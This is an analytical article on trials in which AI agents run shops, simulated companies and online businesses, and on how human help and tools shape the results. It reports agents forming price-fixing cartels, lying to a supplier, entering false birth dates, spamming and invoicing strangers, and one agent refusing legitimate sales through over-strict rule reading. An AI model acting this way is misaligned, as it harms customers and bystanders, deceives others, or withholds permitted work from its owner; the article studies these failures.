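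A café that never throws food away is ordering too little. Suppose a bun costs 10 kronor and sells for 40. Ordering one more is worthwhile if the chance of selling it is above 25%, so a good manager would have buns left over on most days. Mona eliminated food waste but lost sales that didn't appear in its records, including the coffee that people would have bought with their buns.

Andon Labs also has a radio project, Andon FM, which IntuitionLabs lists among the company's main tests. Whether people can find the premises matters much less for a radio station than for a shop.

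### Simulated vending machines

Agents have earned far more in simulations than in these shops. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average over a simulated year, according to Futurism. Epoch AI notes that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the same period, nearly eight times as much.

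In a competitive version, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Claude Opus 5 finished a contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That balance can't be compared directly with Opus 4.6's score, because an agent's earnings here also depend on its rivals.

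Some of the simulated profit came from methods that would be illegal in a real market. Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competitor. In other Andon Labs simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A higher balance earned this way benefits the agent's owner at the expense of its customers.

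Luna was also running on Fable 5 in July, when it told the employee who opened 91 minutes late not to stress. The model was indulgent toward a real employee despite being ruthless toward simulated rivals. The instructions may be one reason, since the simulation tells agents to do whatever it takes to maximize their balance. The employee was also asking for understanding, whereas the rivals were competitors in a contest. And the model may behave differently when it classifies a situation as a game rather than as dealings with real people. Whatever the reason, the simulated results are a poor guide to how the model treats staff.

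Vending-Bench 2 includes some of the problems Andon Labs had with its real machines, such as dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. But few programmers would anticipate an event like a vote that makes Mihir chief executive. The simulation also has no employees to manage and no reporters trying to get a free PlayStation.

### A simulated software company

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a larger simulation built by researchers at Princeton University. An agent runs a fictional software company, NovaMind, for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

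Each simulated customer has a hidden minimum quality that they will accept at a given price, and subscribes if the product exceeds it. The agent sees only what a real manager might see, such as sales records, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. It has to use these to work out what customers want, while competitors keep raising customers' expectations. The agent pays for advertising and development immediately, but the resulting revenue may arrive weeks later, so a growing company can run out of cash before its customers pay.

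The researchers tested 16 models three times each. The table shows some of the results, along with those of a simple program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model.

| Agent | Cash after the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
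| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 |

Only three models finished their best run with more than the original $1 million. Nine others avoided bankruptcy at least once but lost money, and four went bankrupt every time. One of those four was Grok 4.20, which never lasted more than 59 days, although it had won the second season of Alpha Arena.

Reporting the best of three runs makes an unreliable agent look good, because an owner with one company would get only one run. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, it averaged about $3.8 million across the three runs.

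The rule-based program beat every model, but Chen and colleagues had tried many combinations of its settings in the simulation and reported the best, whereas the agents had to learn about the market while running the company. A human newcomer might also lose to the program. Still, its score shows that fixed prices and a focus on a few groups of customers were enough to make a large profit, so a profit was possible in the market where some agents went bankrupt.

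An earlier version of the study had much higher scores. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported $47.15 million for Fable 5, and three models in that version beat the rule-based program. In the revised version none does, although the program's score is unchanged. The results also depend on the scaffold. Fable 5 did worse in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, than with the simple set of tools the researchers had written. GPT-5.6 Sol likewise did worse in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. Both models took far fewer actions per simulated day in the coding tools.

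Cash is also an incomplete measure of how well someone has run a company. In its best run, Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early but had none left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had lost all its customers by day 420. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers until the final week. A dollar counts the same in the score whether or not the company still has subscribers, but a buyer would pay much more for a company that has them.

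CEO-Bench avoids one weakness of Vending-Bench, where a language model plays the suppliers and may reward an agent for promises it can't keep. In CEO-Bench, fixed rules determine almost all outcomes. But these rules reduce the product to a single quality score, which an agent can spend money to raise without ever deciding what the software should do. The simulation therefore can't test well whether an agent can choose things that people want to buy, which was Luna's main problem. It also leaves out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors.

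### Agents bargaining over real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods and included a controlled comparison. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained with the other agents on Slack for a week without consulting its owner. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

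The researchers ran the market four times in parallel, but people exchanged their belongings according to only one run. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Because the people and their belongings were the same in every run, the researchers could measure the effect of the model, which isn't possible with a single shop.

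As a seller, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item on average, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same one for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

People with the weaker model hardly noticed, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this favorable to Opus would occur about one time in six. A customer's satisfaction can therefore be a poor measure of how well an agent has done, especially when the customer can't see what a better agent would have got.

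## Agents told to start a business and make money

Andon Labs rented the premises for Luna and Mona and decided what kind of business each would run. An agent that starts its own business has to choose what to sell, and it has no foot traffic to bring in customers. In the 2026 trials, agents usually managed to put a product online, but hardly anyone bought it.

### The AI Village merchandise contest

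In the AI Village, several models, each with its own computer, work toward a goal that the organizers set while the public watches. In mid-2025, the models competed to make the most profit from their own merchandise stores. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, and its competitors made about $40. Total sales were about $200.

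These figures are rounded and slightly inconsistent. Four agents were running at the time, and if each of the three losers had made $40, total profits would be $246, more than the sales. Perhaps only the better of the losers made that much.

Many customers already watched the Village. For the first part of the contest, they could also talk to the agents in the group chat, which the organizers then closed to humans. The agents therefore started with an audience, and some buyers probably wanted a souvenir of the experiment.

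For at least one contestant, Gemini 2.5 Pro, running the store was harder than finding buyers. It spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded these mistakes in its memory as website faults, so it expected more of them. An agent that could send commands directly to the store instead of using a mouse might have done much better, so the ranking partly reflects how well the agents could operate a web page.

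Opus 4's $126 presumably leaves out the cost of running the model. Even so, the result is odd, because much stronger models lost money a year later when they tried to sell things to strangers.

### An existing app and 24 hours

In July 2026 Bottleneck Labs gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol an iPhone app called GutCheck, which was already in the App Store and had 61 users. The agent had $350, a Mac, unlimited use of the model and 24 hours to grow the business. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue, and that the experiment lost $447.

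Only $99.50 of that came out of the agent's accounts. The rest was presumably the cost of running the model, which read about 320 million tokens (fragments of text, most shorter than a word) during the day.

The agent began sensibly by reviewing the app's users, revenue and code. It found several things to improve and made some legitimate changes, then decided its time was better spent attracting users. But it couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta. Its one success was with the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, who gave it permission to promote the app on the group's forum. When a check for bots blocked the agent, he agreed to post the message himself.

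As the deadline approached, the agent paid a testing service $99.50 for 50 people to try the app, and set up the campaign to give them an incentive to buy it. Any revenue from those purchases would have been Bottleneck Labs' own money returned, minus fees. The agent also sent many unwanted emails to people who had tested an early version.

In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the price six times, starting with a discounted $4.99 a year and ending with a free app. A price that lasts two hours and almost nobody sees can't show what customers are willing to pay. Making the app free might have added users, but it also ruled out revenue from them.

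Some of the trouble came from the set-up. The bank's system for issuing virtual cards was broken, which Bottleneck Labs had not noticed beforehand, and the agent spent considerable effort looking for another way to pay. But the agent also did not detect that its browser had used up the computer's memory, and it lost three of its 24 hours to the resulting crash. Bottleneck Labs chose not to extend the run past its planned end.

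### Seven businesses and eleven visitors

In its second experiment, published in September, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and 72 hours each. It told the agents to make as much money as possible, starting immediately, and they had to come up with the business themselves. The only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself.

The business ideas were plausible. Qwen 3.8 offered to audit code that programmers publish on GitHub. Grok 4.5 sold a résumé-rewriting service, and GPT-5.6 Sol promised to fix a company's landing page (the first page visitors see after clicking an ad) within 48 hours. One programmer wrote publicly that Qwen's audit was useful. He had received it free in exchange for the post, so the recommendation is weak, but it suggests that at least one of the products worked.

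Almost no one saw the seven businesses. Across all of them, Bottleneck Labs counted 11 genuine visitors and 76 times that a paid ad appeared on someone's screen. If 4% of visitors to an ordinary web shop buy something, the chance that 11 visitors buy nothing is about 64%. So the lack of sales is weak evidence about whether the products were any good.

The agents relied on email instead, and sent 2,797 messages. Grok collected job seekers' addresses from a forum thread and emailed them repeatedly. One job seeker complained publicly about getting around three messages a day. GPT-5.6 Sol sent only 20 messages and got no replies.

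Qwen and Grok began sending invoices to people who had ordered nothing when email providers limited how much the two agents could send. Qwen's invoices made up $12,350 of the $12,431 billed to strangers. In its recorded reasoning, Qwen considered whether the invoices were too aggressive and concluded that they were a legitimate way to sell because the recipients had already received a free audit.

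Bottleneck Labs stopped Qwen's run and canceled all the invoices when recipients began to complain. It stopped Grok as soon as it learned what that agent was doing. In Qwen's case, the people being harmed noticed the problem before the company acted on it. This is a weakness in the design, because the company had already seen an agent send spam in July before it gave seven agents email accounts and a broader instruction.

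Even without the invoices, the emails did harm. If each of the 2,797 took half a minute to open and delete, they wasted about 23 hours of other people's time, and they produced no sales. If they had all gone to different people, zero sales would suggest a success rate for unsolicited email below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Many went to the same people, so the evidence is weaker than that, but it gives no reason to think a few hundred more would have helped.

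Most of the agents were also inactive most of the time. One, running on a model called Muse, chose to sleep for more than 40 of its 72 hours. An agent with three days to find its first customers has little reason to pause, though a person waiting for replies might reasonably do so.

### Make Me a Million-Bench

Andon Labs' contest, which began on November 30, 2026, dealt with some of these problems in advance. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. According to Faisal, the rules prohibited cold outreach (messages to people who haven't asked for them) and required the businesses to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

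The refund rule makes the revenue better evidence, because a buyer who felt cheated could get the money back. The last rule excludes plain text, the easiest product for a language model to make. Without it, an agent could sell text that the customer's own chatbot would write for free, and any sales would depend on customers not knowing this.

Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a payment system, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agents could start other agents to help them. Faisal reports that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra asked for it 21 times and that the models passed some tasks to a person.

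| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

Andon Labs published the sales and losses for every business, and the revenue figures come from Faisal. Spending is the sum of the revenue and the losses. None of the figures include the cost of inference, which Andon Labs did not publish.

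The contest ranked models by average profit, and Astra came first because it lost the least. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, and its cheapest business, Exhibit Volume, lost $18 in total. Andon Labs attributes the win to Astra's "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." That was correct under this scoring system, because an agent that left all $5,000 in the bank would have beaten every contestant.

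Astra could have made some sales, but it applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers who were ready to pay. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, which ruled out some of the tools it might have used.

Fable would have won easily on revenue, with Neon second and Astra last. But ranking by revenue alone would have rewarded an agent for spending the whole $1,000 on advertising, however little it earned back. A fairer measure is the share of spending each agent recovered, which gives the same order: Fable took in 41 cents for every dollar it spent, and Neon 9 cents. No agent recovered its costs, and Astra, which sold nothing, would have lost its owner the least money over the 77 hours.

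A longer contest might have made Astra's caution look worse. A business can learn from early advertising which product sells and which wording attracts buyers, then profit from that knowledge for months. The three-day contest left hardly any time to learn anything and then use it. The three models together had spent only about $3,570 of their $15,000 when time ran out.

Neon was the most independent of the three and did several jobs itself that the others passed to a person. It also entered made-up birth dates on two sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and promised customers things it didn't have yet. Its only sale brought in $128 for a business called ClearLoad, which still lost $265.

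### Where the funeral programs' money went

Same Day Funeral Programs, the shop that lost the most, was one of Fable's five. A funeral program is a leaflet given to mourners at a service, with the order of events and usually a photograph. The idea suits the rules well because families are busy and often need a program at short notice, and an agent can write and lay one out within a day.

Fable put up a website and advertised it. Every sale in the contest came through Google Ads, which charges the advertiser when someone clicks on an ad. Two people searched for something related to funeral programs, clicked on Fable's ad, and bought from its website, which was at most three days old. They paid a total of $338, an average of $169 each.

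The shop lost $503, so it must have spent about $841, or $420 for each sale. Andon Labs has not itemized the spending, but most of it probably went to Google, because Faisal attributes Fable's losses to heavy advertising and a small website costs little to host. With the same spending, the shop would have needed five sales to break even.

The economics of such a shop depend on what a visitor is worth compared with what the visit costs:

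profit per click = (conversion rate × price) − cost per click

Fable's conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy, was 1.7% across its businesses, so its 11 sales imply about 650 clicks. The average sale brought in $63, which makes a click worth about $1.08. If all of Fable's spending went to advertising, each click cost $2.64. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because some of the money must have gone to other things.

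Faisal compares the 1.7% with a typical rate of about 4% for shops that people run. He doesn't give a source for that figure, and an established shop has reviews and returning customers that a new one lacks. But chance can't easily explain the whole difference, because with 11 sales from 650 clicks, the true rate is plausibly between about 0.9% and 3%.

If Fable had converted 4% of the same visitors at the same prices, its revenue would have been about $1,640, still $70 less than it spent. A better website or better-chosen visitors could therefore have removed nearly all of the loss, but an ordinary conversion rate would not have produced a profit at these advertising costs. Those costs may have been higher than usual because Fable launched on November 30, which was Cyber Monday, when many online retailers compete for the same advertising space.

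Prices mattered at least as much. Rescheck Desk, which prepared reports that builders need for energy-code permits, made four sales at an average of $79 and lost $134. Two more sales would have put it in profit. Santa Picked Up also made four sales, but at an average of no more than $11, since it and a translation shop together took in only $44. At $11 each, it would have needed more than 20 sales to cover its spending. The builders' reports had an advantage because someone who can't get a permit without a document will pay a good deal for it and will probably search for it by name.

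### A business plan from one prompt

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month, according to his newsletter, One Useful Thing.

Fable considered 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service for people who sell equipment for parks and water systems. Cities discuss such projects in public meetings long before they invite bids, so a sales representative who hears about one early has more time to prepare. Fable read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments and wrote the first issues of the briefing. It also compiled records of the equipment cities already owned, its age and the price they had paid, and drew up prices and a marketing plan for the service.

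It then began to schedule recurring tasks and asked for permission to send public records requests to local governments. Mollick then told it to make a demonstration instead, because he was worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them anything good enough in return. The service never launched, so nobody has paid for it.

Mollick thought the plan plausible, and said he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed it in at the end of a semester. He is well qualified to judge a business plan, but this one, like his students' plans, has not been tested on customers. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%. There is no record of similar forecasts to check that estimate against. The fifteen losses in Andon Labs' contest don't refute it, because the contest lasted 77 hours and the estimate covers a year.

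The idea has a better chance than a shop selling $11 novelties. At a hypothetical price of $100 a month, 17 subscribers would bring in just over $20,000 a year. A briefing that helps someone win one large contract could easily be worth that price. But the agent would still have to find and persuade those 17 people, and Mollick saw gaps in the infrastructure it would need for sales and marketing. He suspects that with a few hours of human work a week, he could make a real attempt at the business.

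### Is finding customers the bottleneck?

Jack Pierse, a co-founder of the venture studio HappyStack Labs, believes AI has made starting a business almost free and instant, and that getting customers is the hardest part. He has an interest in this view because his company spent 18 months developing an AI sales and marketing system, which it offers to the founders it recruits, according to TechCentral.ie's *HappyStack Labs seeks 50 entrepreneurs to build more than 20 Irish businesses*.

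The first half of his claim has good support. In another contest, described on the forum Indie Hackers in *I gave 7 AI agents $100 each to build a startup*, seven coding agents had seven websites online after one day. Only one had spent any money, $10 for a domain name. One agent forgot its own work and built two different startups. A year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed for most of two weeks to list a single product. Human founders report a similar change. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) quotes a newsletter in which the founder Toby Mather, of the start-up Rig, wrote that his company had done 18 months' worth of development in three months.

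Making it cheaper to start a business may not lead to more working businesses, though. Mollick also had Fable write a research paper, which estimated that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Later records of business activity showed no comparable increase. No human has fully checked the paper, and a filing fee is a much smaller obstacle than writing software. Still, if the result holds, many of the people the fee had stopped didn't have a business that customers wanted.

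To make sales, an agent has to reach people and offer them something they will pay for. Bottleneck Labs' agents failed to reach people, and their seven businesses drew only 11 visitors in total. Fable brought in visitors by buying about 650 clicks, but 98% of those visitors left without buying. They may have been the wrong audience, distrusted a new website, or looked at the product and not wanted it. To find out which, a tester would need to know what the visitors had searched for and where on the site they gave up.

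Astra spent about $24 per business on things other than advertising. If Fable's other costs were similar, its five businesses would have made an average profit of about $115 each, instead of a loss, had the same visitors come for free. Opus 4 had roughly this advantage in the AI Village, where the audience was already there, which probably explains much of why an older model made money and a newer one didn't.

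But this profit doesn't include the cost of inference. Bottleneck Labs paid about $400 per agent for its 72-hour runs, even though most of the agents were idle for much of the time. If Fable cost as much to run, each business would have lost about $285 even if its visitors had been free. Some of that cost came from building the product and would not recur, so a longer run would give the agent a better chance of making a profit. But over three days, the cost of running the model could have been as serious an obstacle as the cost of advertising.

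Another test is to give an agent a business that already has customers. Skyfall AI bought three businesses and put an agent called Steve-001 in charge of them. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue has grown by 127.7% at one of them and is still 3% below its level at the time of purchase at another. The growth is encouraging, but a small business can grow by a large percentage with little added revenue, and revenue might also have grown under the former owner. GutCheck also had users from the start, but its agent earned nothing from them in the one day it had.

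People who build companies with AI do find customers. Helena Gagern, who runs a venture fund in San Francisco, told The Irish Times that she had seen companies make tens of millions within their first year without venture capital. An investor is more likely to hear about such companies than about ones that sold nothing. Their founders may also have known their first customers before they had anything to sell, as a former water pump sales representative would if she started Prebid Brief.

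## How human help, tools and legal identity change the result

The result of an experiment with an AI agent comes from the model together with its scaffold, the people who helped it and what it had permission to do. Similarly, when a founder uses AI to build a company, the model doesn't get sole credit for the sales, because the founder chose the tools, opened the bank account and perhaps called the first customers.

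### What a report should record

Some agents need very little help during a run. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded but made two errors, one of which required a person to step in. But Apple accepts apps only from registered developer accounts, which a person or organization has to hold. Counting interventions during the run therefore misses some of what people contributed.

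To let readers judge how much of a result to attribute to the model, a report should record:

- every intervention, with the time, the reason, exactly what the person did, and whether the agent had asked for it
- tasks that people did as a matter of routine, such as restocking shelves, and the hours they spent
- accounts that people opened for the agent, and whose name is on them
- actions that the rules prohibited
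- the time limit, and how much of that time the agent was active
- the inference budget, and how much of it the agent used

To judge how much an agent did by itself, we need to know what kind of help it asked for as well as how often it asked. Astra made 21 requests for help in Make Me a Million-Bench. If they were all for website redesigns, humans would have done much more of the work than if they were all for password resets.

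Even a complete log doesn't show what would have happened without the help. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) points out that an intervention changes the agent's later situation and actions, as well as later occasions to intervene. Suppose a tester repairs a shop's payment link on Monday. The shop then makes sales, some buyers want refunds, and the agent needs help with those too. Without any repair there would have been no refunds, but the tester might have fixed the link on Tuesday instead. The effect of Monday's repair therefore depends on what people would have done later if they hadn't fixed the link that day.

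The paper's solution is to randomize whether a person intervenes at each decision, then compare the outcomes. Researchers can use this to estimate several effects, including that of intervening at a particular decision while later interventions remain random. The method requires many runs, so it suits a short software task much better than a shop with a three-year lease.

### The AI Village fundraisers

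The AI Village has twice told its agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible. According to AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*, the 2025 agents raised $1,984, with $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that the 2026 agents were far more capable but raised only $510.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
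|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4o and others | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others |
| Village chat | Open to human visitors | Agents only |
| Unsolicited outreach | No general ban | Banned unless the organizers approved it |
| Main audience for promotion | People | Other AI agents |

In 2025 the agents worked for about two hours a day over roughly a month. Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved the most: it set up a donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent a press release. Visitors in the chat sometimes helped. When Claude made up an email address for a thank-you message, a human had to tell it that the address wasn't real. The organizers also helped by urging the agents to write fewer planning documents and by replacing the weaker models during the run.

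Visitors also wasted a lot of the agents' time by getting them to play Wordle, build a computer game and write math exercises in Spanish, so it is unclear whether the chat made the agents more productive. The chat did give them an audience, and Tekofsky identifies these viewers as the main source of donations that year.

She thinks the total was lower in 2026 mainly because people were less interested. They could no longer talk to the agents in the chat. By then, many also used agents in their own jobs, so a fundraiser run by AI was less novel.

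The limits on outreach followed problems with the agents' emails. Willison (2025) reports in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* that Village agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and journalists within two weeks, most of them containing false statements. On Christmas Day 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, which had been told to do random acts of kindness, found the programmer Rob Pike's address in a public software record and emailed him to thank him for his work. Pike was furious, and the organizers then told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

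By the 2026 fundraiser, the ban also covered posts on websites that had not invited the agents. The agent Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* that it had canceled a planned post on Indie Hackers and that Hacker News and the EA Forum were off limits. The organizers later introduced a tool for requesting approval, but a bug lost all the first day's requests, according to AI Digest, the Village's website.

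So the agents mostly promoted the campaign to other agents, most of which probably had no money to give. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for AI agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

The agents also had the wrong figure for the previous year's total, $232, so they were aiming too low. They had raised $300 and were celebrating having beaten that total when an organizer corrected them. Although the chat excluded humans, one supporter helped from outside by telling GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had treated as impossible, and by reporting faults on the campaign's web pages. These details come from a summary that a Claude model wrote for AI Digest, so some may be inaccurate.

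With so many changes at once, the drop in donations doesn't show that the models got worse. The 2026 agents produced more than the 2025 agents, including a 29-page website, two videos and two games. The totals are also so small that a few donors could change the result. Seventeen donors gave an average of $30 in 2026, and three more donations of $500 would have closed the gap. For the same reason, the $1,984 raised in 2025 is weak evidence that those agents were good at fundraising.

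A better comparison would run both generations of models in the same weeks, under the same rules, and randomly assign each visitor to one group's donation page. This would show which models raise more money now, but it couldn't recreate the conditions of 2025 because, as Tekofsky notes, the first fundraiser run by AI agents has already happened.

### Upwork's study of expert feedback

In the Village, people helped whenever they felt like it. Upwork studied a more structured kind of help in *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents running on three models 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for. An expert freelancer wrote between 5 and 20 pass-or-fail requirements for each job. If an agent's work failed any requirement marked critical or important, the agent could get written feedback from an expert and try again.

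The team chose easy jobs with a fixed price and a single milestone, and experts checked that the job post and attachments contained everything necessary. Upwork says it deliberately left out open-ended and complex work, which it considers typical of the vast majority of jobs on its platform. Ninety percent of the chosen jobs had budgets between $10 and $200. VentureBeat reports that simple jobs of this kind, priced under $500, account for less than 6% of client spending on Upwork.

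| Model | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after one round of feedback | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 128 (39.8%) | 165 (51.2%) | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 (19.9%) | 104 (32.3%) | 62.5% |
| GPT-5 | 63 (19.6%) | 108 (33.5%) | 71% |

Upwork announced that working with a human raised completion rates by "up to 70%", which matches GPT-5's relative gain, the largest of the three models. Based on the published percentages, the three models together completed 255 jobs alone and 377 with feedback, a relative gain of 48%. The average gain was just under 13 percentage points, so feedback changed the outcome of about one job in eight.

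GPT-5's relative gain is the largest partly because it completed so few jobs without feedback. Feedback helped it complete 45 more jobs and Claude 37 more, but Claude had completed twice as many to begin with. Even with an expert's help, GPT-5 finished fewer jobs than Claude did alone, so a client using GPT-5 could have gained more by switching to Claude than by paying for feedback.

Some of the gain may also have come from having a second try. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this by having the agents repeat failed jobs without feedback. The effect could be large, since GPT-5 passed 19.6% of jobs on the first attempt and a similar share, 19.0%, of the failed jobs it retried with feedback. The failed jobs were presumably harder than average, so GPT-5 would probably have passed fewer of them without feedback, but how much the feedback helped is unknown.

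The experts spent about 20 minutes on each round. At GPT-5's success rate on retries, it takes about five rounds, or an hour and three quarters of an expert's time, to complete one more job. Yi and colleagues give a formula for when the more expensive method is worth it:

break-even job value = extra cost ÷ extra chance of success

If an expert costs $30 an hour, a round of feedback costs $10. Dividing that by 0.19 gives a break-even job value of about $53, so feedback would be worth paying for on a failed $200 job but not on a $20 one. Both job values are within the normal range for this study.

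The agents also had no web access, though they could read text attachments and save files. The sample jobs Upwork published include copying a list of US banks from a website and finding the names and email addresses of marketing managers. An agent without a browser can't do either job honestly, however good the feedback is. With ordinary tools, the same models would probably have completed more jobs alone and might have needed the experts less.

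Upwork has a financial interest in the result, because it makes money by connecting clients with freelancers and would benefit if the best work required both freelancers and AI agents. It told VentureBeat that it was building a system to coordinate the two.

### Under-elicitation in the Remote Labor Index

The agents in the first round of the Remote Labor Index had web access, but Brand and Burnham suspect that the set-up still held them back. They had an hour for each project, whereas the professionals had needed 29 hours on average. An hour is less restrictive for a model because it writes much faster than a person, but rendering a video or loading a large 3D file takes just as long for both. Money was not the constraint, since Mazeika and colleagues report that no attempt exceeded its $30 limit and the average attempt used less than a tenth of that.

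The software was also a poor match for the work. Little of it was ready to use at the start, and the agents' Linux computers couldn't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so the agents used weaker substitutes. A second scaffold, in which the model typed commands instead of using a mouse, steered it toward a few media generators. One of these, Google's Veo 3, was bad at text, so an agent that used it was likely to deliver a video with garbled text. GPT-5 completed four projects with this scaffold and two with the one that let it operate a desktop, although a person would almost certainly have found the desktop more useful.

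By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety had extended the time limit to 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional programs, and provided a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one. Claude models now ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex. A second agent criticized each deliverable before submission.

Scores rose sharply after these changes, but better models arrived at the same time. More time and software were not enough on their own to produce high scores, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still completed only 3.75% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 later ran in much the same scaffold and scored 8.3% and 15.8%. Fable had three times the budget per project, but mainly because it costs more to run, so most of the difference in their scores probably comes from the model.

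The jump from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, from 4.2% to 8.3%, is harder to interpret because the scaffold changed along with the model. To separate the two, the testers would have to run both models in both scaffolds. The results might look like this invented example:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 6% |
| New model | 7% | 16% |

Here the new scaffold adds two points to the old model's score and nine to the new model's. This pattern is plausible, because an agent that can't see what is wrong with its work would gain little from another 23 hours. The scaffold alone accounts for two points of the 12-point rise, and the model alone for three. The other seven appear only when the two are combined, so the rise can't be divided into a share due to the scaffold and a share due to the model.

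Filling in each cell of such a table takes about 137 hours of human work, assuming three judges per project and the average judging time at launch. Small differences between cells would also mean little. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% at one reasoning setting and 2.1% at another, a difference of one project.

### Accounts, identity checks and blocks on bots

An AI model can't own a bank account or be a party to a contract, no matter how good its scaffold is, so a person or company has to pass the bank's identity check and take responsibility for what the agent does. Andon Labs does this for its shops, where its staff also carry out some of the agents' orders. In the AI Village, the organizers gave each agent a Google account, and in 2026 the donations went to the charity through the platform Every.org.

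Many websites also try to keep automated accounts out. In 2025 the Village's o1 was posting comments on Reddit to build the reputation it needed to promote the fundraiser, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot. The Claude models refused to tick a box stating that they were not robots. By the last day of the campaign, the agents had lost access to both of their Twitter accounts, according to AI Digest.

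These barriers favor dishonest agents, because a model that ticks the box gets into the website and one that refuses may have to give up. Gemini 4 Neon's made-up birth dates in Andon Labs' December contest are another example. Testers who rank agents by revenue without checking how the agents got their accounts may reward an agent for lying about what it is.

One view is that such barriers are artificial and testers should remove them. Reddit's policy on bots has nothing to do with how well o1 could write an appeal for money. A new employee can use the company card without proving their identity to a bank because the employer has already done so, and an agent's owner could do the same. Companies can also change their policies overnight, and an agent's measured ability would then jump without any change in the model.

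The opposite view is that getting past these barriers is part of the work. A human founder also has to open a bank account, follow a forum's rules and persuade strangers that a new business is legitimate. Websites have good reasons to block bots, such as preventing unwanted messages, and the Village's 300 emails were probably unwanted. If a person has to open every account and post every message, the owner needs to know this before deciding whether the agent saves any work.

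Both views are reasonable, but they apply to different questions. Someone testing how well a model writes advertisements should give every agent working accounts in advance. An owner testing whether an agent can run a business today should leave the barriers in place and count the human time spent getting past them. One trial can do both if people help only at the barriers and the report lists each occasion. Replayed projects mostly avoid the issue. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, left out work that involved collecting data from websites that forbid bots.

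The barriers also change in response to what agents do. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their experiment a month before publishing it, because an agent that can publish one app with almost no help could also flood the App Store with spam. If Apple then tightens its checks, the next agent could do worse at the same task even if it programs better. Similarly, in the Village, emails from earlier models led to the rules that limited the 2026 fundraiser.

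## What AI companies gain and lose from such tests

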